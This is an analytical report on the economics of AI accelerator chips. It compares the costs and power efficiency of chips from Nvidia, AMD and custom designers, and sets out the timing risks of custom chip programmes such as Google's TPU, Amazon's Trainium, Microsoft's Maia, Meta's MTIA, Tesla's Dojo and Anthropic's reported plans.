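| Nvidia B200 | $1.73 | 1.5 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $1.86 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $2.31 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | $3.57 | 3.1 |

Electricity is a small part of these totals. At an assumed $0.06 per kilowatt-hour, a GB300's all-in power draw of 2.55 kW costs about $0.15 an hour, or 7% of $2.31. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) uses an estimate of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour for Microsoft, which would make it about $0.26 an hour, or 11%.

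A version of the GB300 that did the same work with half the power would save its owner only about 8 cents an hour on electricity. At a site that is already using all its available power, the saved power would be worth far more, because it would also make room for a second chip. When tokens sell for $0.20 per million, each additional kilowatt-hour earns the operator of chip A another $2.40 after all costs, 40 times the assumed price of electricity.

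### Real chips under each limit

For some pairs of chips, the better choice is the same whether power or money is the limit. Rubin costs about 1.5 times as much per hour as the GB300 and also needs more power. Ibarra and colleagues found that its lead per dollar was only a little smaller than its lead per megawatt. Even at moderate speeds, up to 100 tokens per second per user, its tokens cost about a third less than the GB200's. A buyer short of either power or money would prefer Rubin, if it were available.

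The GB300 also produced more tokens per dollar than AMD's MI355X in SemiAnalysis's tests on MiniMax M2.5, an open model, despite costing 54% more per hour. At 43 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.060 on the GB300 and $0.089 on the MI355X. At 81 tokens per second, the gap was smaller, with costs of $0.174 and $0.192. The comparison may overstate the GB300's advantage, because when a system runs prefill and decode on separate chips, SemiAnalysis counts only the prefill chips or only the decode chips.

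In a sponsored test from July 2026, the better chip depends on which limit applies. *AMD Instinct MI355X GPU platform vs NVIDIA HGX B200 GPU platform* (Lewis, Fellows and Moccari, 2026) compares the two chips by running three open models on eight-GPU servers and dividing the output by the average rent from several cloud companies, which was $4.71 an hour for the MI355X and $7.80 for the B200. All figures in the table are for the MI355X relative to the B200. The last two columns are calculated from SemiAnalysis's ownership costs and the chips' power ratings, 1,400 watts for the MI355X and 1,000 watts for the B200.

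| Model | Output per chip | Output per dollar of rent | Output per dollar of ownership | Output per rated watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 2.15 | 1.50 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1.27 | 2.11 | 1.46 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.86 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

A company renting chips at these prices should choose AMD for all three models. A company filling its own site with chips to run Kimi K2.6 would get about the same output per dollar from either vendor, but over 60% more output per rated watt from Nvidia. Including the power used by hosts and networking, which both chips need, would narrow Nvidia's lead per watt.

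The rental result depends heavily on which cloud companies go into the average. Lewis and colleagues included B200 prices of $14.00 from Oracle and $5.89 from RunPod, while the cloud company Vultr charged $3.50. At Vultr's prices for both chips, AMD's advantage on Kimi K2.6 falls from 42% to 16%.

### Huang's argument against cheaper chips

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that cheaper chips are a false saving. In his March keynote, he said of the wrong architecture that "even if it's free, it's not cheap enough" (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026), because the operator still has to build the site. He says an empty site costs about $40 billion per gigawatt over 15 years.

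We can use the example to test that argument about the cost of each token. Spread over 15 years, $40 billion per gigawatt comes to $0.30 an hour for each kilowatt, or $0.61 for a 2 kW chip. Adding this raises A's cost to $3.01 an hour and B's to $1.81. Both chips then make tokens for about $0.084 per million, so the cost of the site cancels B's price advantage.

But if B were free, its tokens would still cost much less than A's. Its operator would pay $0.61 an hour for the site and $0.12 for electricity, or $0.034 per million tokens. A free chip's tokens would cost more than A's only if it produced less than a quarter as many tokens per hour.

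The result is closer for the GB300 and the MI355X. The two chips have the same power rating, so suppose the MI355X also needs 2.55 kW. Even if the chip were free, housing it at Huang's price and powering it would cost about $0.93 an hour. At the output SemiAnalysis measured when each user received 43 tokens per second, that is $0.055 per million tokens, only just below the GB300's $0.060.

The outcome depends on Huang's figure for the cost of the site, which looks high. Epoch AI and Shanu Mathew estimate $30–50 billion for a 1 GW data centre including its chips, though Huang's figure may include 15 years of financing or upkeep. If the site cost half as much as he says, each token from the free MI355X would cost about half as much as one from the GB300.

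Huang's Computex argument is about revenue. CEOInterviews' *Jensen Huang on energy efficiency* (2026) quotes his two premises, that a site with one gigawatt will never have more and that "every token is profitable". If both are true, more tokens per watt always means more revenue. But a more efficient chip is worth buying only if the extra revenue exceeds its extra cost. The analysts at SiliconANGLE (2025) include that condition in their own version of Huang's argument, and count revenue and cost over the chip's lifetime with an allowance for risk.

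Whether A would earn more than a free B depends on the profit margin. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in early 2026. At a 70% margin, a company making tokens with A for $0.067 would charge about $0.22, and A would earn more than even a free B. At 38%, the company would charge about $0.11, and A would earn more than B at B's normal price but less than a free B.

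Huang's revenue argument is therefore sound for a company that has high margins, uses all the power available at its site and can sell everything it produces. It is weak for a company with thin margins and wrong for one with unused power.

He also used it to forecast revenue. In his March example, an operator splits a gigawatt equally among four levels of service, from free to premium, and earns five times as much with Rubin as with Blackwell. He suggested prices for the paid services from $3 per million tokens to perhaps $150 one day.

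Lockwood reads Huang's chart as $30 billion a year for Blackwell and $150 billion for Rubin. He points out that the chart leaves out the cost of the chips and assumes they are busy all year, but he accepts that Rubin is better value than Blackwell and that power is a better basis for comparison than rack space. His own estimate of capital cost, about $10 billion per gigawatt, is far too low. He scaled it up from the $3.3 billion price of a Microsoft data centre, which probably leaves out the chips. Nishball and colleagues put the capital cost of GB300 systems at $37.4 billion per gigawatt.

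### Replacing old chips in a full site

An operator with a full site can install new chips only by removing old ones. What it once paid for the old chips no longer matters. Replacement pays if

(*p* × *q*ₙₑᵥᵥ − *c*ₙₑᵥᵥ) / *e*ₙₑᵥᵥ > (*p* × *q*ₒₗ𝒹 − *r*ₒₗ𝒹) / *e*ₒₗ𝒹

where *r* is only what the operator saves by switching an old chip off, such as electricity and repairs.

Suppose the site holds 62,500 old chips that each draw 1.6 kW, produce 2,000 tokens per second and cost $0.20 an hour to run. Replacing them with chip A would quadruple the site's output but add the full $2.40 an hour for each new chip, so the replacement pays only when a million tokens sell for more than about $0.08.

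If the operator had spare power, it would keep the old chips for much longer, because they cover their running costs at any price above $0.028 and the new chips could go elsewhere. At prices between $0.028 and $0.08, the operator should keep the old chips whether or not power is short. Above $0.08, the old chips are worth removing only if power is short.

At $0.20 per million tokens, the old chips earn about $0.78 an hour for each kilowatt and A earns $2.40. If the conversion closed the site for three months, the new chips would make up the lost profit in about six weeks. Installing liquid cooling in an older hall would add to the cost, while selling the old chips would reduce it.

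A buyer who expects to replace chips early should also spread the purchase price over fewer years. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the full capital cost of a GB200 rack at about $3.9 million in August 2025, or $54,000 per GPU. That is $1.24 per GPU-hour over five years, or $2.06 over three. A power-limited operator's hourly costs may therefore be higher than a standard five-year estimate.

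The evidence on how long GPUs stay useful is mixed. Lockwood cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing falls by 70–80% in two years. But Nishball and colleagues report that the price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose 40% between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, about three years after companies began installing H100s in large numbers. Google assumes a six-year life for its TPUs when it calculates their emissions.

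A customer who rents an H100 also gets a powered, cooled place to run it. Part of the rent may reflect a shortage of such places, so rising rents don't prove that the old chips themselves are valuable. If there is a shortage, the owner might earn more by putting a new chip in the same place.

Some companies have made that switch. Nishball and colleagues attribute part of Anthropic's higher margin to replacing Hoppers with Blackwells. They also found that a GB300 had about 17 times the throughput of an H100 with 8-bit numbers when engineers had tuned both as well as they could. The GB300 draws more power, so it does about 13 times as much work per megawatt, which is still far more than replacement needs to pay off. Operators may keep their Hoppers because newer chips and liquid cooling are in short supply, or because the gap is much smaller on the work they do.

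### Contracts in gigawatts

AI companies now order chips by the gigawatt. The largest recent agreements include these:

- OpenAI and Nvidia signed a letter of intent in September 2025 for at least 10 GW, with Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as the systems went in, according to OpenAI (2025). In OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published in February, Nvidia's investment is $30 billion. StorageNewsletter (2026) reprints OpenAI's terms for the capacity, which are 3 GW for inference and 2 GW for training on Vera Rubin.
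- OpenAI and AMD agreed on 6 GW over several generations of chips in October 2025. The first gigawatt, of AMD's MI450, was to start going in during the second half of 2026 (OpenAI (2025)). AMD also gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as it meets certain milestones, according to Frontier Enterprise's *OpenAI to Deploy 6GW of AMD GPUs*.
- OpenAI and Amazon agreed on 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips in February 2026, as part of $100 billion in additional cloud spending over eight years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI raises $110B at $730B valuation, expands AWS and Nvidia partnerships* (2026) adds that Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI.
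- Meta and AMD agreed on 6 GW in February 2026. AMD (2026) planned to begin shipping the first gigawatt, using a version of the MI450 customised for Meta, in the second half of the year.
- Anthropic, Google and Broadcom agreed in April 2026 on what Anthropic (2026) calls multiple gigawatts of TPUs, starting in 2027. heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* takes the figure of 3.5 GW from a Broadcom filing.
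- Anthropic and Amazon agreed later that month on up to 5 GW for $100 billion. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $20 billion.

A contract for hardware measured in gigawatts suits a buyer that has secured power and expects to install the hardware over several years. The buyer doesn't have to fix the number of chips in advance, and later deliveries should do more computing with the same power. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, a gigawatt of hardware delivered three years from now will do about 2.7 times as much computing as a gigawatt delivered today.

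The gigawatt is also an imprecise unit, because it can refer to either rated chip power or all-in site power. A gigawatt of rated chip power covers nearly twice as many GB300s as a gigawatt of site power. Two contracts for the same number of gigawatts can therefore be for very different amounts of computing.

The investments and share rights make the real price of the chips hard to work out. If AMD's shares rise, OpenAI's right to acquire them works like a discount on AMD's chips. A company may therefore pick a supplier for the financing it offers, even if another supplier's chip delivers more performance per watt.

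### Google's ranking of power above cost

Jouppi and colleagues rank performance per watt above performance per dollar of total cost. They offer no data on Google's purchases to support this ranking, but it fits Google's position, because Google designs its own TPUs and doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on them. When a chip costs little compared with what its tokens earn, the cost term in the formula is small, so profit per kilowatt depends mostly on output per watt. A company that pays more for its chips, or earns less from them, has more reason to include cost in the calculation.

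In *Gigawattonomics*, Bajarin (2026) prefers a measure that includes both. He argues that the best hardware for a given kind of work is whatever brings the highest gross profit per active megawatt, which is close to the profit per kilowatt in the buyer's problem. Power capacity that still lacks chips or software doesn't count as active, so a buyer should multiply the result by the share of its power that will be in use.

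### Buying from several suppliers

Even when power is limited, the largest buyers spread their orders across different chips instead of buying only the most efficient one, so performance per watt is not all that matters to them. Axios' *Nvidia's race to outpace physics* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis figures showing that Nvidia's cumulative share of the market fell from 100% in early 2022 to 65% at the end of 2025.

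One reason is that no supplier can deliver enough chips. Suppose the operator in the example can get only 30,000 of chip A, and tokens sell for $0.20 per million. Those chips bring in $144,000 an hour and leave 40 MW unused. Using that power for 20,000 of chip B raises the total to $206,400 an hour, so B is worth buying even though A earns more per megawatt.

Anthropic seems to have been in this position. In March 2026, Lockwood wrote that the company had turned to Nvidia for capacity because it couldn't build fast enough with Google's and Amazon's chips. Nishball and colleagues add that Nvidia has secured more of the scarce wafers and memory than its rivals.

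Anthropic says that using Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs together also lets it match each kind of work to the chip that suits it best and makes its service more resilient. A second supplier should also help a buyer bargain over price. But each additional type of chip needs its own software, which may cost smaller companies more than they save.

### Delivery dates

A better chip that arrives late can earn less than a worse one available now. Suppose the operator can fill its site with B today or leave it empty until A arrives, and will use whichever it buys until five years from now. A earns more if the wait is under 21 months at a price of $0.20 per million tokens, or under 12 months at $0.10. If token prices are falling, the longest worthwhile wait is shorter, because the operator loses the months when prices are highest.

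Getting capacity quickly was a large part of Anthropic's agreement with Amazon. Anthropic wrote in April that rapid growth had hurt the reliability and performance of its service, especially at peak hours. It expected the agreement to bring useful capacity within three months and nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026.

### Software and reliability

The benefit of an efficient chip also depends on how much of its speed the operator can use. If software problems or breakdowns reduce chip A's output, it makes less profit than B once the loss exceeds 23% at $0.20 per million tokens, or 7% at $0.10. Chip A costs $2.40 an hour whether it works or not, so a small loss of output removes much of its profit.

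Such losses are common early in a chip's life. Patel and Nishball estimated in August 2025 that a GB200 cost about 1.6 times as much to own as an H100, so it had to be at least 1.6 times as fast to match the H100's performance per dollar. Nobody had then completed a large training run on GB200 racks. The copper links between their GPUs were still unreliable, and operators lacked good tools to find the faults.

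Lockwood's account gives a sense of how long the problems lasted. Microsoft had its first GB200 rack running in October 2024, but OpenAI didn't release a model trained entirely on GB200s until February 2026. The racks may have been useful for inference earlier, since inference can tolerate a failed rack more easily than a training job that uses thousands of chips at once.

Rubin should be quicker to install. Ibarra and colleagues expect a faster start because its compute trays have no internal cables, and Huang said a job that used to take two days now takes two hours. Buyers still have to wait for evidence of how often the racks fail in daily use.

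Older hardware has the advantage that engineers have had time to tune its software. Patel and Nishball found that H100s training a GPT-3-sized model went from 34% of their peak speed to 54% during 2024. A buyer comparing chips should give more weight to the output each can reach in its first year or two than to the maximum it may reach later.

### Flexibility between training and inference

A chip that can do only one kind of work may sit idle when demand changes. Suppose an inference-only chip does 30% more work per watt than a general-purpose one, but sits idle for a quarter of the year while the general-purpose chip switches to training. Over the year, the specialised chip does 97.5% as much useful work as the general-purpose one (1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975).

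Bajarin considers flexibility one of the main reasons to pay more for Nvidia's hardware. He estimates that the hardware costs more per gigawatt than the leading custom chips, but finds the premium easier to justify for customers whose mix of work keeps changing. A company with a large, stable workload can tune its software for one cheaper chip and keep that chip in heavy use. But he warns that the cost of developing the software and low use of the chips in the early months can cancel much of the saving.

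Nvidia's plans show how hard it is to predict which specialised chip will be useful. In September 2025, it announced Rubin CPX, a chip for processing very long prompts. Huang didn't mention it at the March 2026 keynote, and Lockwood concludes that Nvidia had dropped it. Huang instead introduced racks of Groq chips, which use a different design to generate tokens very quickly. He advised operators with a lot of high-value coding work to use Groq in about a quarter of the data centre, and advised those who mainly want high throughput to buy only Vera Rubin.

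### How much of the gain the supplier keeps

If buyers are short of power, the maker of the most efficient chip can charge more for it. When two chips need the same power, the highest price at which A is still as good as B is

highest cost of A = cost of B + *p* × (*q* of A − *q* of B)

At $0.20 per million tokens, that is $1.20 + $2.88, or $4.08 an hour. A actually costs $2.40 an hour, so the buyer gains $1.68 an hour by choosing it. If A's maker raised its price enough to bring the cost to $4.08, the maker would take all of that gain, and the buyer would make the same profit with either chip.

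Nvidia doesn't seem to have raised its price per watt much with Rubin. In May, Nishball and colleagues put Rubin's capital cost at $38.1 per watt, only 2% more than the GB300's, even though Rubin does more than twice as much work per watt. In March, Lockwood had suggested that Rubin might cost close to five times as much per watt as Blackwell, since Nvidia tends to set prices by what its chips are worth to buyers.

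They also estimated that a cloud company would need to charge about $4.92 an hour for each Rubin GPU to earn the same return as on a GB300, and that a customer comparing only the cost of peak 8-bit arithmetic could pay up to $12.25 before the GB300 became the better deal. The difference leaves a large gain for Nvidia, cloud companies and AI developers to divide.

Nishball and colleagues suggest that Nvidia is holding its prices down to avoid attention from competition regulators and to keep customers from moving to other chips. Nvidia could still raise its prices. They calculate that computing on Rubin would be much cheaper than on the GB300 even if Nvidia charged 40% more for its servers.

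A buyer can also try to avoid Nvidia's margin, which Nishball and colleagues put at around 75% of the system price. Shan and colleagues report that Broadcom's margins on custom chips are also high, but lower than Nvidia's. For a company that needs gigawatts of capacity, the difference can be large enough to justify the cost and risk of designing its own chip.

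## The risk that a custom chip is overtaken before it ships

A company that designs its own chip has to choose a performance target years before the chip reaches a data centre. Other chipmakers release better products in the meantime, so a design that looked far ahead when it was planned may be ordinary when it arrives. The risk depends on how long the project takes and how fast competing chips improve.

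### From the first hire to working racks

Jouppi and colleagues estimate that an accelerator takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy. The table divides 30 months, the middle of that range, among the main stages. The split is illustrative, and in practice the stages overlap.

| Stage | What engineers do | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Team and architecture | Study the models the chip will run and choose its memory, number formats and network | 7 |
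| Detailed design and verification | Turn the architecture into circuits and look for errors | 12 |
| Tape-out and first silicon | Send the finished design to a factory, which makes the first chips | 4 |
| Testing | Run real programs on those chips | 3 |
| Volume production | Order chips in quantity and install them | 4 |

SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) describes several ways to verify a chip design. Engineers first simulate the chip. They later load the design onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that can mimic other processors and gives more detailed readings than a simulation. Formal verification checks the design under every combination of operating conditions.

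Mistakes are far more expensive to fix after tape-out. Reuters reported in March 2025 that a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes three to six months, with no guarantee that the chip will work. If finding and fixing a serious fault takes two months, making new chips takes four and testing them takes three, one failed version delays the project by nine months.

Programmers can start writing software before the first chips exist. OpenAI wrote a simulator that predicts the speed of its Jalapeño chip to within 5%, according to Shan and colleagues. Google saves time by keeping the same basic design from one TPU to the next, so most of its tuned software carries over. Google's teams can have models ready on the day a new TPU comes out, while outside developers can't start on a commercial chip until its maker releases it.

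Installation can also delay a finished chip. A TPU v3 system couldn't run until Google had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and their cables, so one late part delayed the whole system. Since TPU v4, optical switches have let Google use each group of 64 chips as soon as it is ready.

Even a fast project like Jalapeño is expected to take about two and a half years from the first hiring to the first installed chips, and three and a half to deliver most of them. OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024 and reached tape-out about 16 months later, in November 2025. By August 2026 its engineers had spent three months testing the first chips, and a corrected version was already in the factory. OpenAI expects to install a limited number by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues report that most of the planned output will come at the end of 2027. SiliconANGLE says the design took only nine months,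 which probably excludes the early work on the team and architecture.

### The threshold

Let *a* be the custom chip's planned performance per watt, divided by that of the best commercial chip on sale when the team sets its target. If commercial chips improve by a factor of *g* each year and the custom chip arrives *T* years later, then

lead on arrival = *a* / *g*ᵀ

The custom chip is ahead when it ships only if *a*, its performance per watt relative to the chips available when the project starts, is greater than *g*ᵀ, where *g* is the factor by which competing chips improve each year and *T* is the length of the project in years. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and the project takes 2.5 years, the threshold is 1.4²·⁵, or about 2.3. A nine-month delay raises it by nearly 30%, to about 3.0.

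| Yearly improvement in commercial chips | Threshold after 2 years | After 2.5 years | After 3.25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 1.4 times | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 1.6 times | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Part of each year's improvement comes from better factories and memory, which a custom chip can use too. If these raise performance per watt by a factor of 1.2 a year, they give every new chip a factor of about 1.6 over 2.5 years, and the team needs another 1.5 or so from its own design to keep up. It gets the full benefit only if it plans for the manufacturing process and memory expected to be available at launch, and those may be late.

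The threshold also keeps rising during production. Custom chips delivered a year after the first batch compete with commercial chips that are 1.4 times as efficient as those available at the custom chip's launch. A company can limit the damage by starting its next design early. According to Axios, OpenAI was well into developing a second-generation chip in August 2026 and had begun planning a third.

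A better chip from a competitor matters less once the company has paid for its own chips and installed them. If the better chip comes out before the company places its main production order, the company has to either order an inferior chip or write off the cost of the design.

### Why a smooth rate misleads

Commercial chips improve in steps, so a custom chip's position depends on how many launches happen during the project. Suppose a rival launches a chip every two years, each with double the performance per watt of the last, which averages to a factor of about 1.4 a year. A 2.5-year project with a random start date has a 75% chance of spanning exactly one launch and a 25% chance of spanning two.

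A team that plans for 2.5 times the performance per watt of today's best chip would finish 8% ahead if rival chips improved smoothly, as the formula assumes. If they instead improved in steps, the team would finish 25% ahead after one rival launch and 37% behind after two. A one-month delay could therefore put the team behind if the second launch fell within it, while a year's delay with no launch might make no difference.

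Patel and Singh write that the main vendors now aim to release new accelerators roughly every year. With smaller and more frequent steps, the outcome would depend less on luck. If each yearly release were 1.4 times as good as the last, the threshold for a 2.5-year project would be either 2.0 or 2.7, depending on whether two or three releases came out during the project.

The gain from one chip generation to the next also depends on the workload. On DeepSeek R1, Rubin's lead over a GB200 rack running 2025 software was less than 3 times at low speeds but about 6 times at 200 tokens per second per user. At a growth rate of 1.4 times a year, a sixfold gain would take more than five years. Newer GB200 software narrows the gap, but a team designing a chip for fast responses would still have had to beat Rubin at the high speeds where its lead was larger.

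### What changes the threshold

The formula assumes that the two chips cost the same, but a custom chip should be cheaper because its owner doesn't pay a commercial seller's profit margin. Suppose a commercial chip produces 36 million tokens an hour and costs $2.40 an hour, and a custom chip uses the same power but costs $1.20 an hour. The table shows how much the custom chip must produce to be equally profitable, and how that changes the threshold of 2.3.

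| What limits the operator | Output needed, relative to the commercial chip | Threshold after 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Power, with tokens selling at $0.20 per million | 83% | 1.9 |
| Power, with tokens selling at $0.10 per million | 67% | 1.5 |
| Money | 50% | 1.2 |

A custom chip can therefore lose on performance per watt and still be worth making, especially if its owner has power to spare.

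The owner also has to recover the cost of the design. At an assumed $500 million, the design adds $2,500 to the cost of each chip if 200,000 are made, or about 6 cents an hour over five years. If only 20,000 are made, it adds 57 cents an hour, nearly half of the $1.20 saving.

Patel and Singh conclude that custom chips do best on large, stable workloads. A company whose models change during the project may end up with a chip that has too little memory or lacks a number format it now needs. SiliconANGLE points out that a chip designed together with the models it will run can avoid such mismatches, but this works only if the model team can predict what it will need two or three years ahead.

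A shortage of commercial chips lowers the threshold further, because without an inferior custom chip the rack may sit empty. But a custom chip often needs the same TSMC production lines and high-bandwidth memory as its commercial rivals, in which case designing one doesn't increase supply. The owner gains most if it can use a different factory or has reserved capacity early.

A custom chip can pay for itself without much use if it helps the company negotiate lower prices for commercial chips. A company that spends $20 billion a year on them would save $600 million a year from a 3% price cut. But the sellers have to believe that the company would switch, so it probably can't get this discount if its own design is obviously behind.

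Commercial chipmakers have delays too. In 2024, Nvidia had to change the masks for Blackwell because too many of the chips were defective, and it moved volume production to the end of the year. If a rival's whole schedule slips by nine months, the threshold falls by about 22%.

### Five programmes compared

The histories of five large programmes show how often these risks materialised. For companies that have made several chips, the table gives the case most relevant to timing.

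| Programme | Plan | Slip | Main Nvidia rival on arrival | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Train its own models on its own chips from 2017 | None announced | V100 in 2017, GB300 in 2025 | Five training generations, with large outside customers |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Launch in late 2025 | None announced | GB300 | Shipping, with a successor in development |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Mass production in 2025 | At least six months | GB300, with Rubin seven months behind | In use since January 2026 |
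| Meta MTIA | Run its own inference chip in 2022 | Cancelled after a small test | A100 | Later chips in use, mainly for recommendations |
| Tesla Dojo | Running in 2022 | About a year | H100 | Team disbanded in 2025, work restarted in 2026 |

### Google's TPUs

Google has kept its chip programme going for a decade, even though its chips usually haven't been the fastest. The table compares peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, using Google's figures and Nvidia's datasheets.

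| TPU | Peak speed | Nvidia chip of the same period | Peak speed | TPU relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 (2017) | 46 | V100 | 125 | 37% |
| TPU v3 (2018) | 123 | V100 | 125 | 98% |
| TPU v4 (2021) | 275 | A100 | 312 | 88% |
| TPU v5p (2023) | 459 | H100 | 989 | 46% |
| Ironwood (2025) | 2,307 | GB300 | 2,500 | 92% |

None of the five custom chips was faster than its Nvidia rival by this measure. Some may have been more efficient, since the comparison leaves out power, memory and the network. The results are consistent with the view that custom chips don't need to be faster if their owner avoids the seller's margin and can use them in very large numbers.

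The TPUs also remained useful when the models they ran changed. In 2016, multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network that Google used largely for recommendations, made up 61% of the work. Transformers reached 21% of Google's workload 15 months after the date Jouppi and colleagues give for the paper that introduced them, and 60% by 2022. A chip takes longer than 15 months to design and install, so a team that began just before the paper came out would have finished after Transformers had already reached a fifth of the workload. Google's design still worked because Transformers also rely on matrix arithmetic.

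The first TPU had a serious weakness in its ordinary memory, which was too slow. Google fixed this in the second generation by switching to high-bandwidth memory, which was 30 times as fast. A company that judged its programme by the first chip alone might have cancelled it. This account comes from Google's own engineers, who have little reason to dwell on projects that failed.

### Amazon's Trainium

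Amazon has become faster at getting its chips to customers. It announced the first Trainium in December 2020 and made it generally available 22 months later. Trainium2 and Trainium3 each took about a year, with Trainium3 shipping from December 2025. Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) notes that Amazon gave no date for Trainium4 but usually makes chips available about a year after announcing them.

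At the launch, Amazon said that a Trainium3 UltraServer, its largest single system, had over four times the computing speed of its predecessor, four times the energy efficiency and nearly four times the memory bandwidth. The first two figures imply that the new system draws about as much power as the old one, which would be surprising because it holds up to 144 chips and the old one held 64. Amazon may have measured efficiency on a particular job whose speed rose more than peak speed did.

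Each Trainium3 chip has about half the GB300's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless ordered gigawatts of Trainium capacity from Amazon. But Amazon has invested billions of dollars in both companies, so their orders are weaker evidence of the chip's quality than orders from independent customers would be.

### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft introduced its first AI chip, Maia 100, in November 2023. In June 2025, The Information reported that mass production of the next one, code-named Braga, had slipped by at least six months into 2026. It attributed the delay to unexpected design changes, too few staff and high turnover, and expected the chip to perform well below Nvidia's Blackwell.

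Microsoft launched the chip as Maia 200 in January 2026. It is rated at 750 watts and has a peak of just over 10,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, about the same as a GB200 and a third less than a GB300. Its peak per rated watt is 13.3 trillion operations per second, compared with 10.7 trillion for the GB300, so on paper Maia 200 does more work per watt than Blackwell.

Maia 200 lost its lead seven months after its launch, when Rubin began reaching customers in August 2026. Shan and colleagues give Rubin's peak as 17,500 trillion operations per second for each of its two processor dies. At Rubin's full rating of 2,300 watts, the two dies together reach 15.2 trillion operations per second per watt, 14% more than Maia 200. Without its six-month delay, Maia 200 would have led for about 13 months.

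Microsoft emphasised cost, claiming 30% better performance per dollar than its newest existing hardware. If that is accurate, the chip could still be worth using where Microsoft has power to spare. Fortune reported in December 2025 that the company planned to rely more on its own chips.

### Meta's MTIA

Meta has cancelled at least two of its own chips but continued to develop others. According to Reuters, it dropped an early inference chip after a disappointing small-scale test and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022. It then developed more modest chips for the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements, a large workload that Meta knows well. Those later chips went into regular use.

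Meta had more trouble when it moved on to larger chips. The Information reported in February 2026 that Meta had scrapped its most advanced training chip because of design problems. Shan and colleagues wrote in August that Meta's and Microsoft's programmes had yet to succeed despite years of work, and concluded that avoiding Nvidia's margin isn't enough alone. That judgement is harsh, since both companies use their own chips, but neither has yet replaced much of what it buys from Nvidia and AMD.

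In March 2026, Meta announced four chips, the MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500, with the last two due in 2027. It aims to release a new chip about every six months by reusing parts of earlier designs. If it can keep to that schedule, missing one release would mean forgoing an improvement of only about 18%, assuming chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year. The plan is a sensible response to the threshold, although Meta has yet to show that it can deliver large chips that quickly.

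### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla's D1 is the clearest case of a chip that rivals overtook before it shipped. Tesla presented it in August 2021 as the basis of Dojo, a supercomputer for training its self-driving software, and Elon Musk expected Dojo to be running the next year. The D1 had a peak of 362 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 400 watts, 16% more than the 312 trillion of Nvidia's A100 at the same power.

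When Tesla started production in July 2023, Nvidia was already selling the H100, which does about 1.4 trillion operations per second for each rated watt, compared with 0.9 trillion for Tesla's D1. The D1 had gone from 16% ahead of Nvidia's chips in performance per watt to 36% behind, and Tesla bought tens of thousands of H100s.

Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Tesla had disbanded the Dojo team. Musk confirmed it and called Dojo's second version "an evolutionary dead end", because Tesla's plans had converged on AI6, a chip it was designing for cars and robots as well as data centres. In January 2026 he said work on a third Dojo would restart. Peak figures don't prove that Nvidia's progress ended the project, since Tesla also lost key staff and was splitting its engineers between two chip designs.

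### Anthropic's chip plans in late 2026

Anthropic is at the start of this process. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*, described the project in July as early-stage, with no commitment to a design. Anthropic confirmed in August that it was building an in-house team and would design the chip and its future language models together.

Anthropic also hired Amir Salek, who ran Google's TPU business until 2022. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, credits him with the first seven generations of TPU. Google released the seventh, Ironwood, in late 2025, so work on it must have begun about three years earlier, while Salek was still in charge. If Anthropic's project takes two to three years from August 2026, its first chip will arrive between the middle of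 2028 and the middle of 2029.

More specific reports appeared in October, but Anthropic has not confirmed them. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* names Samsung as the manufacturer. *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026), from the small Hungarian news site HardverFokusz.hu, gives no source. It adds that Broadcom is handling the design work and that the first run will be about 200,000 chips, and it lists a rated power of 1,300 watts and a peak of 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

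Those figures would make it a poor chip for an operator short of power. They work out to 3.1 trillion operations per second per watt, about a tenth more than the H100 of 2022 and less than the GB300's 3.6. Either the specifications are wrong or Anthropic has other priorities. *Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs* (Liu, 2026) suggests that the company wants cheaper inference more than top performance. Deccan Chronicle adds that a chip of its own could help it cope with shortages, and using Samsung would let it avoid the queue at TSMC.

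Even if the chip works well, most of Anthropic's computing will come from other companies' hardware. The reported 200,000 chips would be rated at 260 MW in total, while Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google cover several gigawatts. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's contracts for TPUs and GPUs at $800 billion. Less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. An inference chip could probably also handle some of the research, because reinforcement learning involves generating a lot of text, but it couldn't handle the rest.

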